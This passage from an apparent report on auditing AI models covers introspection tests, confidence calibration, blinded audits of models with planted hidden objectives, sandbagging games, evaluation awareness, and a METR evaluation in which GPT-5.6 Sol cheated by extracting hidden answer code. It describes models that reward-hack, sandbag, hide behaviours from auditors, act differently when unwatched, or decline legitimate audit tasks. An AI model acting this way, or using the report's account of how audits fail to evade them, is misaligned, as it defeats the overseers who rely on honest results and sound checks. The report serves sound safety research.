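These results conflict less with those of Mayne and colleagues than they seem to. A model's explanation of a decision it has just made is a different kind of report from a general forecast of its behavior, and may well be more informative. Mayne and colleagues also claim evidence of privileged access, because a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer.

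However, those other models had not learned how the first one behaved. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. A model's explanations may therefore contain information that an outsider lacks at first but can learn by observing enough of the model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues' result is evidence that observation isn't enough for some simple behaviours.

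### Concepts inserted into the activations

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, compared models' reports with an internal state set by the experiment. Lindsey first recorded a model's activations in response to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. A trial was a success only if the model reported an injected thought and named the right concept, and did so before the concept had appeared in its text, since it could otherwise have inferred the answer from its own words.

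Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and position in the network. In 100 trials without an injected concept, neither it nor any other publicly released Claude model reported one. The injected patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain its successes.

In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked about it. The model normally disowned the word as an accident, but if the matching concept had been in its activations beforehand, it accepted the word as intentional. That answer depended on an internal state, but it was wrong about who had written the word.

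By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that a concept is present, and the model succeeds in 20% of trials and gives false alarms in 3%, a report raises that probability to about 87%, while no report lowers it only to about 45%.

Later work has reproduced the effect in open-weight models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, a Google model, and found modest detection rates with no false alarms. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model claimed to detect a concept in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its reports did not indicate whether a concept had been injected. The ability appeared only after later training, particularly training that compares preferred and rejected answers.

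That training can also suppress accurate reports. When the researchers removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a denial may reflect this habit more than what the model detected.

The wording of the prompt also affects results. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-70B was right 75% of the time without background material and 38% of the time after reading a document that encouraged introspection, but the same document improved Qwen-32B's results. An evaluator who tried only one wording could have greatly overestimated or underestimated either model's ability to introspect.

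It is also unclear what the models are detecting. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that they can't reliably tell interference with their activations from manipulation of their input. If so, they may notice only that something is unusual. But Lindsey found that models could copy out a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over the same words, which suggests that they can sometimes tell an injected concept from the text they were given. A concept such as bread is also far simpler than a goal, and nobody has inserted a known goal in this way and checked whether a model reports it. Lindsey stresses that models usually fail at this kind of task and that injection puts them in an unnatural situation.

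### Stated confidence and accuracy

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models with their accuracy on 200 questions. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models scored better than the human tester.

The measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 95% scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. Several models did worse than a "calibrated-random baseline", presumably a guesser that states its true chance of being right. With four options, it would always state 25% and score about 0.19.

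This comparison makes the models look worse than they are. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.21, also worse than the guesser's score. The Brier score depends partly on how uncertain the results are, and a guesser's frequent failures are easier to predict than this model's results. To find out whether a model is overconfident, an evaluator should compare its average confidence with its accuracy.

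Other results do point to overconfidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations that found that models were systematically overconfident, that how the evaluator asked had a large effect, and that no method of asking worked best everywhere. The confidence that small models report is particularly uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence does.

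A model can therefore contain better information about its accuracy than it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' accuracy from their activations, then adjusted the activations so that stated confidence matched the estimate. This substantially lowered the calibration error in every model tested. Training may cause some of the mismatch. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites an analysis by Xie and colleagues in which models that learned by imitating examples tended towards calibrated confidence, while training for reward made them overconfident.

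Even a perfectly calibrated model may have no discrimination, meaning that its stated confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This happens, for example, if it states 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time. An evaluator should therefore check both calibration and discrimination on questions like those the model will face, and repeat the check after any change in how the model is asked for its confidence.

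### Checks that need only inputs and outputs

Researchers validated these reports with internal access, an answer key, measurements of behaviour, or controlled changes to the input. A black-box evaluator can use all of these except internal access. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and then make controlled edits to the prompt to find its cause.

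In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. The program's two parameters were named "max" and "min" but did not work as a maximum and a minimum. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigators renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. If the model had attributed its error to the names, an evaluator could have confirmed this without trusting its explanation. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs one or two dollars when another model runs it.

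Internal access did not help with the same kind of question. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Adding three tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled features did not improve its predictions. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find faults that researchers planted, so the result may depend on how a behaviour arose.

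Editing the prompt can identify only causes in the prompt. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, but never writes that it has, an evaluator may not find an edit that removes only that recognition. A goal that the model has in every conversation is even harder to identify this way, because no edit to the prompt removes it.

An evaluator can ask a model whether it has a hidden goal, and an admission would be worth following up because it suggests specific behaviour to test for. A denial is much less informative, because models tend to describe themselves favourably and may have learned to deny having internal states at all. A model would therefore probably deny having a hidden goal whether or not it had one.

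## Blinded audits of systems with planted faults

Researchers can estimate how often an auditing method misses hidden goals or other faults by planting faults in systems, hiding them from the auditor, and checking whether the auditor finds them. The auditor may be a person, a team or another model.

The researchers should fix the scoring rules before the audit starts, because a judge who knows the answer can read a vague report as a success. They should also include systems with no planted fault, so that they can count false alarms. An auditor who reports every possible fault in every system will find all the planted ones, but the reports won't show which faults each system actually has.

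Researchers can estimate both probabilities in the likelihood ratio by testing auditors on flawed and clean systems, but the estimates are imprecise when there are few systems. If an auditor raises no false alarms on three clean systems, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63%.

### Models that predict the outcome of a stroke

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used this design on small medical models. They trained four types of model, including logistic regressions and neural networks, on records from a trial that enrolled 19,435 stroke patients in the 1990s. Each model takes 25 facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, and predicts either the risk of death within six months or the risk of death or dependency at six months. This gave eight clean models. Liu and Yang made three flawed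 copies of each, with one type of flaw per copy:

- the model underestimates the risk for a particular group, such as women who have lost half their field of vision;
- a known risk factor works backwards, so that older patients, for example, get a lower predicted risk;
- the predicted risk jumps at an arbitrary point, such as an age of 69.

Flaws of the first and third types changed the log-odds by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27% or 73%.

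The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could run calculations and get a model's predictions for any patients it invented, but it could not see inside the model. Its prompt asked it to find problems of the three types without mentioning that anyone had planted them. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, and a program scored its reports by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Before the first run, they discovered that their tool's error messages exposed the code that added the flaws, and corrected this. They also checked all of Astra's calls to the tool and found no attempt to look inside the tool in the query-only runs.

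Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed risk factor. The three runs on each model always agreed, so 23 successes in 24 models is a more accurate count, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%.

Liu and Yang wrote a script to search for the flaws, and it found all 24. They knew the three types of flaw when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had to devise its own search and supply its own medical knowledge, but its prompt also named the three types. Neither result shows how well an auditor would do without being told what kind of fault to look for.

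### Too many reported problems

Astra reported 1,132 problems, and the program could check 1,089 of them against the model. To pass, a reported group or jump had to shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a reported reversal had to appear in the risk factor's average effect. Of the 1,089 problems checked, 655 (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected about 10% to fail.

Liu and Yang then classified the failed reports. In 412 cases, Astra had described something real that was too small to pass. In another 79, the model behaved as described for at least 5% of patients but not on average. Liu and Yang could not find the problems described in the other 164, which make up 15% of the checkable reports. Because they chose these categories after seeing the results, the breakdown is weaker evidence than the original 60% failure rate, but it suggests that Astra invented far fewer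 problems than that rate implies. Most of Astra's reports concerned two types of model whose predictions change in small steps by construction.

Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs (88%) on clean models, compared with at least 96% of runs on flawed ones, so an evaluator learns almost nothing from the mere fact that it reported a problem. The order of the list is more useful, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models, while the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of the 24 runs on clean models.

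These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 3.8 when the first problem Astra lists passes the check. If one model in 20 is flawed, that raises the probability that a model is flawed from 5% to about 17%. If the first problem fails the check, or Astra lists none, the probability falls to about 0.4%. That is much more reassuring than the pass in the report's opening example, which lowered the probability only to 3.2%. But the estimate depends on just eight clean models, and it applies only to flaws of similar types and sizes.

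Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. On average, the formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for simpler formulas fitted by an analyst. But an accurate description of a model may not be true of patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs.

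### Queries and weights on small networks

In a secondary test, Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of the two neural networks without planted faults. Its formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation with the weights and 94.7% without them. This comparison measures how well Astra described the models, not how well it found faults.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers did compare the two on planted faults. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the relationship in all 39 runs, including 12 in which it could only query the network. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship.

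Liu and Yang trained another network on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it learned to underestimate their risk. Astra identified this group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. On a matching network trained on correct records, it raised a false alarm in one of six runs, when it had the weights. When Astra had to read the weights without running calculations, it became unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights. Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to run calculations mattered and access to the weights did not.

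This is convincing for networks like these, which respond fairly smoothly to each input and have at most 20 inputs, so there are no more than 190 pairs to examine. The planted flaws in the stroke models also affected between 1% and 96% of patients, so a random sample of 300 patients would have a 95% chance of including someone affected by even the rarest flaw. A language model, by contrast, can take any text as input, and a fault may appear only on a subject that the auditor never raises.

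The simulated networks also showed that an audit can depend heavily on the auditor's instructions. When Astra had no tools and a one-sentence instruction, it declined 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to audit or repair a network, usually arguing that the request had no unique answer. It stopped refusing when a paragraph told it to make reasonable choices and continue. An evaluator who counted a refusal as a clean result would have misjudged both the auditor and the network.

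### Language models with hidden behaviours

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues applied the design to a language model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave the model a hidden objective, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it), and trained it to conceal this. Blinded teams with different levels of access then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With only four teams and one model, the result is weak evidence of how often auditors succeed or how much their access mattered.

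People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. All had further training to stop them confessing.

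The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if another model judged any of them right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User-message sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
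| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a chat message. In user-message sampling, it writes what the user might say next. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. These methods helped only when a second model generated a varied set of prompts and the tool ran them all. On its own, the agent did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

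User-message sampling was particularly good at revealing the model that flattered Anthropic's staff. When this model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely identified it through chat alone.

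### Tools that read or change activations

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that need internal access. Two change the model's activations and three interpret them. Of those three, sparse autoencoders break activations down into labelled features, activation oracles describe them in words, and the logit lens turns intermediate activations into the words the model seems likely to produce.

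None of the five did as well overall as the three tools with generated prompts. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger form of training against confession, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with them than with chat alone.

The tools that use a model's internals sometimes worked well for a particular behaviour. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chat, 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. But the agent also succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the tools that generate prompts, which need no internal access.

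Evidence from inside the model doesn't help if the auditor misinterprets it. When a model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of such problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Changing activations to make models more honest led some of them to falsely confess to misconduct they had not learned, and the agent wasted time investigating it. A more capable agent might use the same tools better.

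### What the AuditBench success rates mean

The opening example assumed that 60% of defective models pass a test. In AuditBench, the agent missed the hidden behaviour in 64.5% of runs with chat alone and 42% with the best tool. If the agent never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 5% to about 3.3% with chat alone and 2.2% with the best tool. False alarms would make both of these final probabilities higher.

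Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from AuditBench, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the agent was instructed to find one. The agent also had ten guesses, so it could succeed with nine wrong answers. An evaluator who didn't know the behaviour would have to work out which guess was right, and for a model with no hidden behaviour all ten would be wrong. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes fairer instructions, in which the auditor learns only that a model "may" have a hidden behaviour and can answer that it has none. But they also require the auditor to commit to the most likely behaviour even when the evidence is weak.

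Sheshadri and colleagues classify text completion, user-message sampling and prefilling as black-box tools because they read only outputs, but these tools require control over the exact text that enters the model. Many public APIs accept only ordinary chat messages and add the markers for each speaker themselves. An outsider using such an API can't run the tools that reached 58.0% and 53.2%, so the 35.5% for chat better indicates what they could achieve.

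The best tool, text completion, also worked much better on some models than on others. With it, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. All four groups were the same size, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on models that had learned from conversations. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

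### Models that underperform on purpose

A sandbagging audit is different because the auditor has to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming or lacks the ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues set up a contest between two teams, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute. The red team prepared five models and chose the tests. Two of the models sandbagged on at least one test, which the researchers confirmed with a password that restored the models' full performance.

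The other three models were benign, so false alarms could be counted, which was not possible in the game by Marks and colleagues. The red team had given two of these benign models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

A blue team of three or four auditors could prompt the models as they liked and compare each with a smaller model they knew was benign. To win, they had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign one. They also had to support each accusation with evidence the referee found sufficiently clear.

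In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' activations as well as their outputs, but could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct solutions.

| Model | Truth | Team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on several tests | 25% | 96% |
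| Oak | Sandbagging on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team judged only Oak correctly in the first phase. It accused all three benign models and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated some probabilities to meet the 90% threshold, but that doesn't explain why it found Cedar, a sandbagging model, the least suspicious of the five.

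The team raised a false alarm about Yew, a copy of the small benign model it was using for comparison, with extra layers that had no effect. The team expected a more capable model and became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An automated reader of transcripts made a similar mistake with Baobab, taking a score of 49.9% on a science test as a possible sign that the model was aiming for a score that would look neither too weak nor too strong.

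The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, as we would expect from the proof that sufficiently exact sandbagging leaves no trace in the outputs. Prompts that might have brought out hidden ability were also misleading, because several raised benign models' scores more than Cedar's.

In an easier trial game, the team had caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, and hadn't accused any benign ones. Sandbagging can therefore leave visible signs, but an auditor can't count on them.

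### What internal access and training added

In the first phase, the team also used probes, so it was not a pure test of black-box auditing. The probes were simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's activations whether it was playing an honest or a dishonest character. They gave Cedar consistently high scores across many tests. The team didn't trust the probes, but Taylor and colleagues judge that relying on them would have improved the team's predictions somewhat.

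The team had some reason not to rely on the probes. Double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, and the team could not separate this effect from any real sign of deception. The probes also failed to detect Oak's sandbagging. The team had tested the probes by asking models to underperform and checking whether the probe scores rose. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team rightly ignored its probe.

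Training helped more. The team took one correct solution to a test question, trained the model on it repeatedly, and measured how much its score on the whole test improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which led the team to the right conclusion.

The team stopped suspecting Oak because training it on other tests had no effect on its hacking score, and they didn't have time to train it on the hacking test itself. Later analysis found that training on one solution to the hacking test would have raised Oak's score on it by about 35 percentage points. The team judged two of the five models correctly in the second phase.

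Benign models can improve too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science test after training on one solution, and the team continued to accuse it of sandbagging. A gain shows that a model can do better than it did, but not that it was deliberately holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible underperformance before they measure a dangerous ability, whether or not they can tell what caused it. Training on one example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on every test where they had sandbagged.

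They also tried adding random noise to the weights after the game. On tests where a model sandbagged, its best score with noise was on average 9% higher than its normal score, compared with 4% on tests where it did not. The results varied too much for an auditor to rely on them.

These figures come from one blue team and ten models, including the trial game, so they can't provide a reliable detection rate. The team was also short of time. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew if it had trained both on the relevant tests. Even so, after 160 hours of work in the first phase, the team was wrong about four of the five models.

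### Is black-box access insufficient?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. These experiments support some of their claims more than others.

The best-supported claim is that fine-tuning can reveal abilities and tendencies that ordinary questions miss. Cedar is one example, and Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) provide others in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They made five models that behaved badly only when their instructions implied that nobody was checking. One, for example, failed to warn users of obvious dangers. They paired each model with a control that always behaved well. They could not distinguish the models from their controls using ten prompting attacks, with 100 replies per attack from each model.

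They then trained every model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour while allowing only a small share of its weights to change. Models that already had the behaviour were faster than their controls at learning to show it everywhere. For most behaviours, the difference was largest when 3% to 10% of the weights could change. Neither model learned anything when too few weights could change, and both learned easily when too many could.

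An auditor who uses this method must first suspect a specific behaviour and provide examples of it. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. But the auditor may not need to see the weights, because developers already offer fine-tuning through APIs, which Kane and colleagues suggest adapting for audits. For language models, permission to fine-tune may therefore be a more useful addition to chat access than permission to read activations.

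Casper and colleagues also argued that studying a model's internals can provide stronger evidence about its knowledge and abilities. For example, if a model's activations contained no information about a user's politics, an auditor could be more confident that the model doesn't adapt its answers to them. The audits only partly support this argument. Probes gave a useful warning about Cedar, and activation oracles helped with some behaviours in AuditBench. But the same kinds of evidence caused false alarms, and the best tools in AuditBench did not use activations. Internal access helps only if the auditor has tools that work and a reason to trust them.

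They also claim that no finite number of queries can guarantee a system's behaviour without further assumptions. The audits of language models are consistent with this, since auditors who saw only outputs often missed faults. The audits of small medical models qualify the claim, because the assumptions are reasonable when a model has 25 known inputs and its flaws affect many patients. Queries alone were enough to find nearly every flaw in these models, so a hospital could audit one without asking the vendor for the weights.

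Casper and colleagues also warned that black-box results can mislead because they depend on which inputs the auditor chooses. This happened repeatedly in the sandbagging game, but the probes and the attempts to make models more honest misled auditors too.

Fixing a fault generally requires more access than finding one. In the simulated medical networks, Liu and Yang asked Astra to edit the weights so that the network no longer underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65. Astra's best edits removed most of the error, but a simple script did slightly better.

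These audits do not test two other parts of the argument. The first is that auditors with the weights can produce stronger attacks by calculating which small changes to an input will make a model fail. The rules of the sandbagging game excluded such calculations in the first phase, and AuditBench did not include them. The second is that documents and training data help auditors find faults. User-message sampling gives some indirect support for this, because it worked by getting the model to reproduce something like its training data. An auditor who could read the actual data might have found the same clue more easily.

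### Planted faults and natural ones

Detection rates for planted faults apply to natural faults only if the two leave similar signs. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief, narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that develop gradually in ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues give reasons why natural sandbagging could be easier or harder to detect than the planted kind. Their models had learned directly when to underperform, whereas a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to work out a plan in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it. But such a model might also resist the training that exposed Cedar.

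The way researchers plant a fault can determine which tool finds it. Text completion did very well on models that had learned the planted behaviours from documents, probably because training on documents also involves continuing plain text, but it did poorly on models that had learned the same behaviours from conversations. Nobody knows whether either group resembles a commercial model with a natural fault, or which group is closer.

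A clean model in these experiments has no planted fault, but it may have other faults. Llama had quirks before anyone changed it, and an agent that reported a real one would have received no credit in AuditBench. The simulated medical networks had also learned false relationships between laboratory values during training. Three networks trained on different samples of the same patients agreed on some of these false relationships, so agreement between models did not show that a relationship was real. Some reports that researchers count as false alarms may therefore describe natural faults.

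Auditors also can't use planted faults to estimate how common natural ones are. The 5% in the calculations above is an assumption, and planting more faults would not make it more accurate.

Some experiments come closer to ordinary training. The network that underestimated the risk for women farmers learned to do so from incomplete records, as a real medical model could. Kane and colleagues also tested their method on behaviours that nobody had planted, including the tendency of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, to claim that it had run code when it had not. After training on examples with only 5% of the trainable weights free to change, the model showed this behaviour at 64% of the level it reached with all of them free. For angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, the figure was 0%.

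Chowdhury and colleagues had already found the false claims about running code by automatically searching a very large number of prompts, so Kane and colleagues knew to look for them. That search needed only the model's outputs. It had found no prompts that produced the angry outbursts or the drug recommendations, so Kane and colleagues used these as controls. Such a test can include only natural faults that somebody has already found, so it can't measure how often auditors miss the faults that nobody has found.

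## What tests and incidents show about frontier models

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they can check an auditor's verdict against the truth, but nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a commercial model. Evaluators of commercial models have to rely on test results, incident records, and what developers publish about their own models. They can often establish from this evidence that a behaviour occurred, but it is much harder to work out how often it went unseen or why it happened.

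### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than it would in real use, which would make the results too reassuring. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving any differently.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. If these figures come from counting remarks in the model's reasoning, the model may have recognised more tests or just mentioned it more often when it did.

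If the remarks are sincere, such a count gives a minimum for how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, and otherwise misbehaves as often as it would in use. If it recognises 20.6% of tests and remarks on all of them, its true rate of misbehaviour is about 1.26 times the measured one. If it recognises 90% but still remarks on only 20.6%, the true rate is ten times the measured one, though the evaluator sees the same number of remarks.

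*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compared models' answers about being tested with what their activations contain. The study used 11 open-weight models and 400 texts, half labelled as evaluation and half as real use. Manek asked each model which kind it was reading.

For the internal measure, Manek took 203 other pairs of prompts and subtracted a model's average activations for real use from its average activations for evaluation. Manek then scored each of the 400 texts by how strongly the model's activations matched this difference, and calculated how well the scores separated the two kinds of text. As with the discrimination scores for human judges, 0.5 means the separation is no better than guessing and 1 means it is perfect.

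An internal score of 0.75 can't be compared directly with 60% correct answers. The third column of the table therefore converts each internal score into the accuracy of the best single cut-off, assuming the scores for the two kinds of text follow bell curves of equal width.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Internal score | Accuracy the internal signal would allow | Accuracy of the model's answers |
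|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5) | 0.711 | 65% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 0.791 | 72% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 0.792 | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 0.690 | 64% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14) | 0.754 | 69% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 0.730 | 67% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 (2) | 0.756 | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 0.660 | 61% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 0.586 | 56% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 0.873 | 79% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.694 | 64% | 52% |

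For most of the models, the activations contained more information about the kind of text than the answers did. Two of the Qwen models answered no better than chance, although their activations separated the texts fairly well. An evaluator who relied only on these models' answers would have concluded that they couldn't tell a test from real use. The smallest Llama model had the widest gap, but it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the texts. The smallest Gemma model was an exception, with better answers than its internal score would suggest.

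The comparison somewhat favors the internal measure, because Manek measured the signal at every layer and reported the best layer for each model, chosen on the same 400 texts. In the two largest Qwen models, the best layer was among the very first, where the network has hardly begun to combine words. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and so make it available earlier. But a signal this early may reflect little more than which words the text contains, which a program could detect by counting words, without being aware of anything. Manek also cautions that such a pattern shows that information is available inside the model, not that the model uses it.

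The results count against a simple link between size and awareness. Manek cites work by Chaudhary and colleagues, who found that evaluation awareness grew steadily with model size but usually tested only one or two sizes from each family. Manek tested more sizes per family and found that, as size increased, the internal score rose and fell among the Qwen models and declined steadily among the Gemma models. All 11 models are far smaller than today's leading commercial models, so the results don't show how aware those are. They do suggest that evaluators shouldn't extrapolate from a small model to a large one, even within a family.

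Neither measure shows whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. An evaluator could compare misbehaviour in transcripts with and without a remark about testing, but the scenarios that prompt such remarks probably differ in other ways. They may be less realistic or offer more obvious temptations. A better experiment would weaken the internal pattern, run the same scenarios again and see whether behaviour changes. It would also need a control that disturbs the activations just as much in an unrelated way, because any disturbance might change behaviour. Manek did not run such an experiment, but names these interventions, which require white-box access, as the way to find out what the signal does.

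### One set of runs, three scores

Evaluators can also disagree about a model when they have the same outputs. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to measure the model's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

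The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

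| How detected cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same. Suppose, for example, that the model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its time horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours. If the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts, the model has solved three out of six, and the horizon is exactly 20 hours.

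Counting cheating as failure estimates how much work the model will complete within the rules. That is useful to a customer who wants working software, but it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. Counting cheating as success estimates how often the model gets a passing score by any means, which reflects its skill at finding holes in the test more than its skill at the task.

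Discarding the attempts is fair only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. A model probably cheats more on tasks it finds hard, so the remaining tasks would overstate its ability. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

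Even METR's usual rule depends on METR detecting the cheating. If METR missed it, the attempt counted as a success and raised the estimate. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might have scored differently under slightly different instructions.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which is independent of OpenAI, and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had produced and shared. The outside evaluation therefore relied partly on the company whose model it was evaluating.

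OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information also limited METR's independence. METR understood OpenAI's review of its report as a check for confidential material and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But because OpenAI had this right, METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Misbehaviour that is easy to see

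METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly overtly, and that OpenAI found such incidents and reported them to METR. It took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

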